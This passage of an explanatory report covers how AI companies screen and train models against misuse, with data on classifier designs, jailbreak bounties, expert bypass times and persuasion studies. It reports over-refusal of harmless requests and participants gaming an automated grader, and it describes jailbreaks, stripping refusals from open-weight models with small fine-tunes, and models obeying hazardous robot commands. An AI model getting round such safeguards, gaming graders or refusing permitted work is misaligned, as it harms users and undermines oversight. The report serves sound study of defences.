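Prevalence, an estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears on a platform, is more informative because it can include posts the filters missed. But it can change for several reasons, as Meta's explanations show. The figures for late 2025 come from the integrity reports, and the later ones from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

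| Category | Period | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | First half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | Late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Changes to reviewers' training and procedures |
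| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | First half of 2026 | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement |

Meta does not attribute any of these changes to evasion, but evasion would be slow to show up in the prevalence estimate. The estimate depends on reviewers' labels, and reviewers may also fail to understand a code that gets past the filter.

Rates of mistaken removal also need a clear denominator. Meta says about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct at the end of June 2026, so about one action in 12 was a mistake. In its previous report, Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both can be true because the first figures cover only posts Meta acted on, while the second includes hundreds of billions of posts, most of which it left alone.

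### Evidence that enforcement can still reduce harm

Imperfect moderation can protect readers even if it doesn't change how the people who write the posts behave. In two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved (*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, 2026). Nextdoor's users deal with people who live nearby, so they may have less reason to evade a filter than an anonymous group that wants to spread offensive content.

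Research on eating disorder communities offers some evidence that moderation has a wider benefit. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions on X, Reddit and TikTok and found that users on all three expressed concerns and sought support in similar ways, but that platforms with weaker moderation, such as X, allowed toxic groups to form and amplify pro-anorexia messages. Other differences between the platforms may explain part of this result, but it is still a reason not to conclude from the Instagram study that restrictions are useless.

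Some measures also change what people post. The Nextdoor paper summarises an earlier randomised trial in which Twitter asked people to reconsider offensive replies before sending them. People who saw the prompt sent fewer offensive replies and posted fewer offensive tweets later. A brief interruption may be enough to change what people do, as with barriers on bridges.

The same paper cites research on stronger enforcement. After Reddit banned several prominent communities in 2015, users who stayed on the site posted less hate speech, though this doesn't show what the users who left did elsewhere. Researchers associated NetzDG, a German law that regulates online hate speech, with fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. The finding on crime is especially useful because the count would include crimes that followed from hateful posts on other websites.

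## Classifiers that screen what AI models are asked and answer

AI companies use classifiers to screen conversations, much as platforms use them to screen posts. A platform's classifier checks what a person has already written, but an AI company can also check its own model's answer as the model writes it and stop the answer partway through.

### How a safeguard classifier works

Some of the best-documented classifiers come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built its first version, starting with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow questions about common medicines and prohibit questions about acquiring restricted chemicals.

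An AI model without refusal training then wrote a large number of questions and answers of both kinds. The developers translated and rephrased these, added known jailbreaks and ordinary harmless conversations, and trained a language model to tell harmful content from harmless. Because most of the examples are artificial, the developers can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating more examples. This avoids the shortage of real examples that Facebook blamed for its failure to recognise the Christchurch broadcast.

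A company can instead give a general-purpose model a written policy and have it reason about each case. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* evaluates models built to do this. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better, and that the reasoning can be slow and use a lot of computing power.

Anthropic's 2025 design had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's message. The output classifier read the reply as the model produced it, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and kept updating its estimate of the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If pₖ is the estimate after k tokens, the system stops the reply as soon as

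pₖ > T,

where T is the threshold. One high estimate is enough to stop a reply, so a long harmless reply has more chances to cause a false alarm than a short one.

Because a lower threshold also stops more harmless replies, Sharma and colleagues started by limiting false alarms. For multi-turn conversations in one collection of everyday chats, for instance, they let the classifiers raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points. They then tried different pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within their limits. The company thus decides how many harmless requests it will block, and the miss rate follows from that decision. The measured miss rate applies only to jailbreaks like those in the test collection.

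### The 2025 prototype and the practical version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it too cautious for everyday use. They invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic describes the effort as "over 3,000 hours".

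The participants had to find a single method that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions, which is what "no universal jailbreak" meant in the test.

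Harmful information still got through. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report succeeded on five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports. Some of these successes may be overstated, because participants often found ways to satisfy the grader without obtaining much useful information. The prize money gave them an incentive to exploit the grader used to measure the safeguard's performance.

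Sharma and colleagues required answers to every question because they were worried about a novice who needs help with nearly every step of a long process and can't tell whether an answer is right. If such a person had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers use a similar calculation as an illustration, but it overstates the protection if the person can retry the failed steps or find the missing information elsewhere.

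The researchers then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. They tested it only on the topic of chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

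The two best-known results therefore come from different systems. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks refused nearly half of all traffic. The practical version refused few harmless requests, but it had undergone only automated tests.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a system guarded by its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, and that another had come close.

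The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers after a successful attack.

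### The 2026 version

The output classifier in the first design checked replies without the user's question, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in light of that question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the question and reply together. This was harder to get past but took about 50% more computation to run.

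To reduce computation, the researchers added a lightweight first screen. In the final design, this is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a harmfulness score from the numbers a model computes internally while writing a reply. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

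If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to the stronger classifier and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination caught more jailbreaks than either part alone, and the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, meaning its decisions didn't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

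The researchers also paid people to attack four designs using eight questions about weapons. They called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it succeeded on more than five questions, and they again required a score at least half that of an unguarded model.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Refusals on real traffic | Added computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
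| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

No jailbreak succeeded on all eight questions against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Four had done so against the separate classifiers and one against the exchange classifier. For the two-stage design without a probe, Cunningham and colleagues claim only that no single jailbreak drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paid volunteers' failure to find one for the final design is therefore limited evidence about what experts could do to it.

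It is much clearer that the final design saves computing than that it improves security. If it were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would still produce only 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests. The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% may also overstate the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073% when they built and tested their own version of the first design.

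Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak methods to difficult science questions, which Claude Opus 4 normally answered correctly 74.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who relies on such answers may fail even after getting past the classifier, although the difference between the methods suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

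### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own experts attack AI models and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert using a publicly known weakness got past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in about 10 minutes. Getting past the second model's safeguards took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak, which the institute defines as one that works across a range of malicious requests. The institute says the universal jailbreaks it found reliably drew out prohibited answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards.

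In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's attack team, compares how long it took to jailbreak a single model for different harms. The team needed about 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Since the model was the same, its general ability can't explain the gap. Davies attributes the gap to the developer's investment in protecting against a narrow set of biological requests, for example with separate classifiers and extra training.

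Data from a public attack competition support this explanation, because differences in general ability between models accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. But investment may not fully explain the gap between biology and other subjects, because the institute also thinks that harms with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to block.

These times come from one highly skilled team, and Davies calls them a "pretty rough metric". They also depend on the team's tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

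### Models released in 2026

Protection still varies widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, a lower bar than Anthropic's, which requires success on every question. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the subjects tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

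That figure is the cost of searching with one set of known techniques. FAR.AI deliberately modelled a low-effort attacker, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. According to the security website Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that experts at the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in another test the institute took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT.

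OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and outside attacks. A test of the next flagship model shows how a classifier can make up for a fault in the model it protects. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused these requests even without the classifiers.

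Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers intended to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) soon reported that the restriction had failed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a bypass that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks.

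Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak may get a blocked request through without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes such cases from narrow jailbreaks, which allow one harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which allow a whole class of them. It said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

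Anthropic has an interest in describing its own product's failures as minor, but the comparison with weaker models is a useful test that others can repeat. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that the company also disputed a separate claim, saying that some of the outputs a researcher had presented did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only publicly available information.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. That rate is for a known attack and is weak evidence of how often the next one will succeed. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

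False alarms were an even bigger problem in biology. Anthropic initially diverted almost all biology questions from Fable 5 to a less capable model, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. This reduced the number of diverted questions by about 85%. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no miss rate from before or after the change.

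### Errors in screening for self-harm

Classifiers also miss serious cases when nobody is trying to get past them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) discusses people who use ChatGPT in a crisis. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

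Changing the threshold works more reliably for people in distress than it would against a jailbreaker, because people in distress are not trying to evade it. The difficulty is the number of false alarms it produces.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier detects 99% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows the results for a million messages.

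| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicide risk | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| No such signs | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,490 | 989,510 | 1,000,000 |

Only 495 of the 10,490 alerts are right, or about 4.7%. In general, if π is the base rate, r the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only five correct alerts, so it would barely change the share of alerts that are correct.

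Lowering a threshold can therefore add many false alarms even when it improves detection. If it raises detection from 90% to 99% and false alarms from 0.1% to 1%, it will catch 45 more messages per million and wrongly flag about 9,000 more, or 200 for each additional one it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alert. Showing 200 people an unnecessary link to a crisis line does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do a great deal. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

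A second stage can help here too. Suppose a slower classifier checks the 10,490 alerts, confirms 95% of the correct ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. About 470 correct alerts and 100 false ones will remain, so 82% of the remaining alerts will be correct. But the second classifier will also reject about 25 correct alerts, and those messages will be missed. The calculation assumes that the second classifier isn't misled by the same features as the first, such as song lyrics or a novelist's dialogue.

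Low base rates also make the problem hard to measure. If OpenAI had estimated how common these messages are by counting alerts from the first classifier in this example, it would have reported 1.05% instead of 0.05%. The company warns that small differences in method can change its estimates significantly. An overall detection rate can also hide a group that a safeguard nearly always misses, like the patients with normal laboratory results in the test of ChatGPT Health.

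The same arithmetic applies to weapons. If one exchange in 100,000 were dangerous and a system refused one in 2,000, at most 2% of its refusals would be correct.

### How much protection a few hours provide

One reading of the evidence is that every system can be jailbroken. The UK institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system in its trends report, and Anthropic itself says it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant. A company that considers its model too dangerous to release without classifiers should therefore expect somebody to get past them.

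The other reading is that requiring several hours of expert work will deter most attackers. Many people who might misuse a chatbot lack the skill or patience for it, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. This is plausible, but the tests timed people who had been asked to keep trying, so they did not measure how many real attackers give up.

The time needed to find a first jailbreak can also overstate the cost to later attackers. Seven hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $700, or 70 cents per person if 1,000 people use the jailbreak. The initial cost continues to deter attackers only if the finder keeps the method private or the company blocks it before it spreads.

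The value of deterring most attackers depends on how much harm the rest can do. If 10,000 people want help writing scam messages and a classifier stops 99% of them, the remaining 100 will probably do a small part of the damage that all 10,000 would have done. If ten groups want help with a biological weapon and the classifier stops nine, the tenth could still cause a catastrophe, and a well-funded group is the least likely to give up after seven hours. Deterring most attackers is least reassuring in biology, the area where companies have invested most in classifiers.

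FAR.AI also expects attackers refused by one model to try several others. As with other displaced harm, strong classifiers on the most capable model still help if poorly defended models can't do the same work. The UK institute argues that these classifiers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give governments and others time to prepare. The delay is temporary, because the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, and each new developer has to choose whether to pay for the same protection.

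## Training models to refuse or to respond safely

Refusal training makes a model less likely to write a harmful answer, while a classifier has to catch one that the model would otherwise deliver. Refusal training can therefore offer some protection even where a company runs no classifier.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a large collection of writing, which includes dangerous instructions. Developers then usually train it in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair requests with good replies and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader (often another AI model) scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the grader rewards refusing harmful requests and answering others helpfully, the model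 gradually learns to respond differently to the two kinds of request.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made the safety training examples for its o1 and o3 models. The company gave a model each request and a written safety policy, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and used another model to discard unsafe answers. It then trained the new model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, leaving out the policy so that the model would learn to apply the rules without being shown them.

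Reinforcement learning raises the average score that a grader gives a model's replies to the requests used in training. The model's replies to other requests depend on how well that training generalizes. Most people's requests resemble the training examples fairly closely, but an attacker can choose any request and will keep looking for one where the training fails.

### Requests unlike the training examples

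*Jailbroken* (2023) gives two reasons why safety training fails. Developers train models towards goals that can conflict, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and general training covers a far wider range of material than safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains that safety training uses relatively little data and that models tend to fit the patterns in that data too closely. A model can therefore be capable of answering an unusual request but fail to treat it like the requests it learned to refuse.

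Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. o3 was trained to respond based on the user's apparent intent, and the wording changed that apparent intent but not what the answer would enable someone to do.

The same weakness appears when nobody is looking for it. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18–25% when the models controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models also controlled a real robot by directing the position of its grippers, and they refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every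 text request but never refused when it controlled the real robot.

Some of these failures were perceptual. For example, two models misidentified a doll as a bag. To separate recognition from refusal, Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of the objects. In text, models told that they were controlling a robot refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples. With the same list, they never refused it when they controlled the simulated arm. The experiment used only one wording for each task and few trials per model, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. But four of the five instructions sounded ordinary, and a well-meaning person who overlooked the danger could have given them.

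Developers can help a model apply its safety training to more situations by training it on a wider range of cases or by teaching it to reason about the rules. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that teaching models to reason this way improved their resistance to unfamiliar attacks, though it still did worse than the best existing methods on some of them.

### Why more capable models are not much safer

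General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks in a competition that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

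The UK AI Security Institute compared the success rates of selected attacks from the competition with the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat more resistant, but a model's score was a poor guide to its resistance. A straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).

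Comparisons between individual models support the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on ability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. The smaller o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different resistance to attack. More reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

The sample is small, however. If the calculation used the 19 models in the published benchmark, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.17 to 0.67, which would not rule out a fairly strong correlation. The competition also included prompt injection, so it measured more than the refusal of harmful requests.

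Later results suggest that targeted training matters more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits new robustness training for the model's high refusal rates on a fixed set of attacks. Half of the attacks came from an automated attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against other attackers that adapted over several turns. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally protect the model for these tests, so the improvement came from the model itself.

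The gap between Astra and the older models on the fixed set is harder to interpret, because the attacks were designed to defeat those older models. A newer model will usually score higher on a set of an older model's known failures, even if it is no better overall. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first will score 0% and the second 95%.

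### What ordinary persuasion achieves

People can weaken a model's refusals without technical skill. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven well-known persuasion techniques on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for help making six regulated substances, and compared each persuasive request with a similar one without the technique. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied with 35.3% of requests without a persuasion technique and 51.3% of requests with one. The most effective technique raised compliance from 47% to 83%, and the least effective from 19% to 26%.

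The 35.3% is not a typical rate for harmful requests. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because they could not have measured an effect on requests that always got the same response. A reply could also count as compliance even if it left out important details.

Average compliance with the comparison requests ranged from 19% to 57%, depending on the surrounding text, although they all asked about the same six substances. Changing the context without any deliberate persuasion could therefore affect compliance more than the average persuasion technique did.

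An earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, an older model, found a rise from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models reason before they answer and seem harder to persuade, but the requests were different too, so the two increases are not directly comparable. Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared completely.

These tests were still static, because the researchers wrote the requests in advance and the software did not choose a new technique after a refusal. The study shows that simple social pressure works, but because the researchers included a leading expert on persuasion, it does not show how often untrained people would think of an effective kind. Someone who tried several techniques and kept the best would probably do better than the study's average.

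### Models that anyone can alter

People who use a model through a company's website can change only what they ask, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and change the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can remove trained-in refusals from such models with few resources. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded, and users can switch off any classifier supplied with them. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

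In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several small open models on only ten harmful examples. Afterwards, 72% to 79% of attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the test. A larger model with 14 billion parameters also lost most of its tendency to refuse.

*RefusalGuard* proposes a way to fine-tune a model while preserving its refusals. This could help a business adapt an open model without accidentally making it unsafe. It can't stop people who want to remove the refusals, because they can use ordinary fine-tuning instead. Refusal training in an open-weight model therefore mainly protects people who don't try to remove it. One person can also alter a model and share the result, so others need no skill to get a model without refusals.

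### Long conversations with people in distress

A person in crisis usually isn't trying to undo a model's safety training, but a long conversation can still weaken it. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that parts of ChatGPT's safety training could degrade as an exchange grew longer. The model might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that broke its safety rules after many more messages.

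Long conversations are riskier even if the model does not get worse as they go on. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a conversation with 300 replies has a 26% chance of containing at least one dangerous reply. Degradation adds to this risk by making later replies more likely to be dangerous. OpenAI did not explain what causes the degradation. Training mostly on short exchanges could cause it, because a conversation with hundreds of messages would be unlike anything in the training set.

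OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 to improve its replies in conversations involving suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, or emotional reliance. Emotional reliance here means an attachment to the chatbot that damages a person's relationships, wellbeing or other commitments. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users given in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

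More than 170 clinicians contributed by writing model answers, rating replies or advising the company. To measure the results, OpenAI estimated how replies had changed in real traffic, had an automated grader score replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate over 1,800 replies. The first two measures compared the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

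| Area | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Compliance on difficult test | Fall in undesired replies against GPT-4o, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

All three measures show substantial improvements, but of different sizes. On the psychosis and mania test, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with 65% in real traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a likely reason for the difference. The company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This favours a new model, as would testing it on attacks collected against an old one.

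The clinicians' figures are also lower than OpenAI's other estimates suggest. In August the company said GPT-5 had reduced poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. A further 65% reduction would bring the total to about 74%, since 0.75 × 0.35 is 0.26, but the clinicians found reductions of 39–52%. They may have seen harder conversations than most users have, or they may have judged replies differently from OpenAI's automated grader.

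Clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies. This is far from unanimous, though better than the 50% expected from random guessing if half the replies were undesirable. A score of 91% therefore means the grader found most replies consistent with OpenAI's definitions, but a clinician might still object to many of them.

OpenAI wrote those definitions, built the tests and reported the results. Willison complained that the company published "vanishingly little detail" about what its benchmarks test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that the mental health scores only record whether a reply complied with the company's policy, which it can do without helping anyone.

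Independent studies found more mixed results. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched three months after the update, often failed to appear. Many of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested stopped recommending outside help once the user had declined it. Neither study repeated OpenAI's tests, so their results don't contradict its figures.

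### Signs that emerge over time

A request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside earlier messages. A question about medicine doses, for example, means something different if the same person said goodbye to friends an hour ago. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect such signs within a conversation. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation into another for a limited time.

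In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the training improved the rate of safe replies by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the signs of risk were spread across several conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gave no starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

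Summaries can also introduce errors. Graders gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note about self-harm could make the model unnecessarily cautious in a later conversation. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without summaries, but an average over ordinary chats would barely reflect the effect on the few people with an inaccurate note.

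### When refusing is the failure

A one-line refusal withholds the information from someone who asks how to make a weapon, but if someone says they want to die, the same reply withholds help and may end the conversation. A safe reply to that person has to decline any request for a method while still responding to them, for instance by asking whether they are in immediate danger and suggesting someone to call. Counting refusals would give the wrong result for these users, because a model could refuse every time without helping any of them.

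OpenAI's newer method, safe completion, judges the reply instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. For each reply, one grader gives a safety score s and another a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A detailed reply that seriously violates the policy has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe reply that offers useful alternatives might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness includes support for the user's wellbeing, so a model can get a high score without doing what the user asked.

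The formula does not make safety an absolute limit. A reply with a minor violation might have s = 0.8 and h = 0.9, giving it a score of 0.72, which is higher than the entirely safe reply's score. Which reply scores higher therefore depends largely on how severely the safety grader marks borderline cases.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 requests drawn from ChatGPT traffic. Safe completions improved safety when the user's intent was unclear and left it about the same when intent was plainly harmless or malicious, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. In a separate comparison, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful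 in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The remaining failures were also less serious. Graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies to questions about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so safe completions may not explain the whole difference. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes how other researchers have also moved from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

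OpenAI's comparison used a fixed set of requests. It shows that safe completions help with ambiguous questions as people normally ask them, but it did not test how the method performs when someone uses each partial answer to plan the next question. In the simulations by Zheng and colleagues, even well-meaning follow-up questions made models' replies more harmful on average.

### The cost of refusing too much

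Developers can make a model harder to jailbreak by teaching it to refuse anything that resembles an attack, but many harmless requests also resemble attacks. The model may then refuse a nurse asking about lethal doses or a novelist writing about a murder. Refusing harmless requests like these is called over-refusal.

Over-refusal can endanger a person in distress. A model trained to avoid any discussion of suicide would give a jailbreaker less information, but it would also turn away someone who wanted to talk. A developer therefore can't choose the right amount of caution from jailbreak scores alone.

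In March 2026 OpenAI tried to reduce over-refusal with GPT-5.3 Instant. According to VentureBeat, the company said that the previous model often refused harmless questions or sounded "overly cautious or preachy". The new model refused less but scored worse on safety tests for self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable self-harm replies during live trials and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The lower test scores may have resulted from the change in refusals or from other changes to the model.

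Better training can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. The company trained it to apply stricter limits to users already flagged as high-risk, including on subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses. Most people therefore avoid the extra refusals, but anyone flagged by mistake will face them.

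### Do gains last longer without an opponent?

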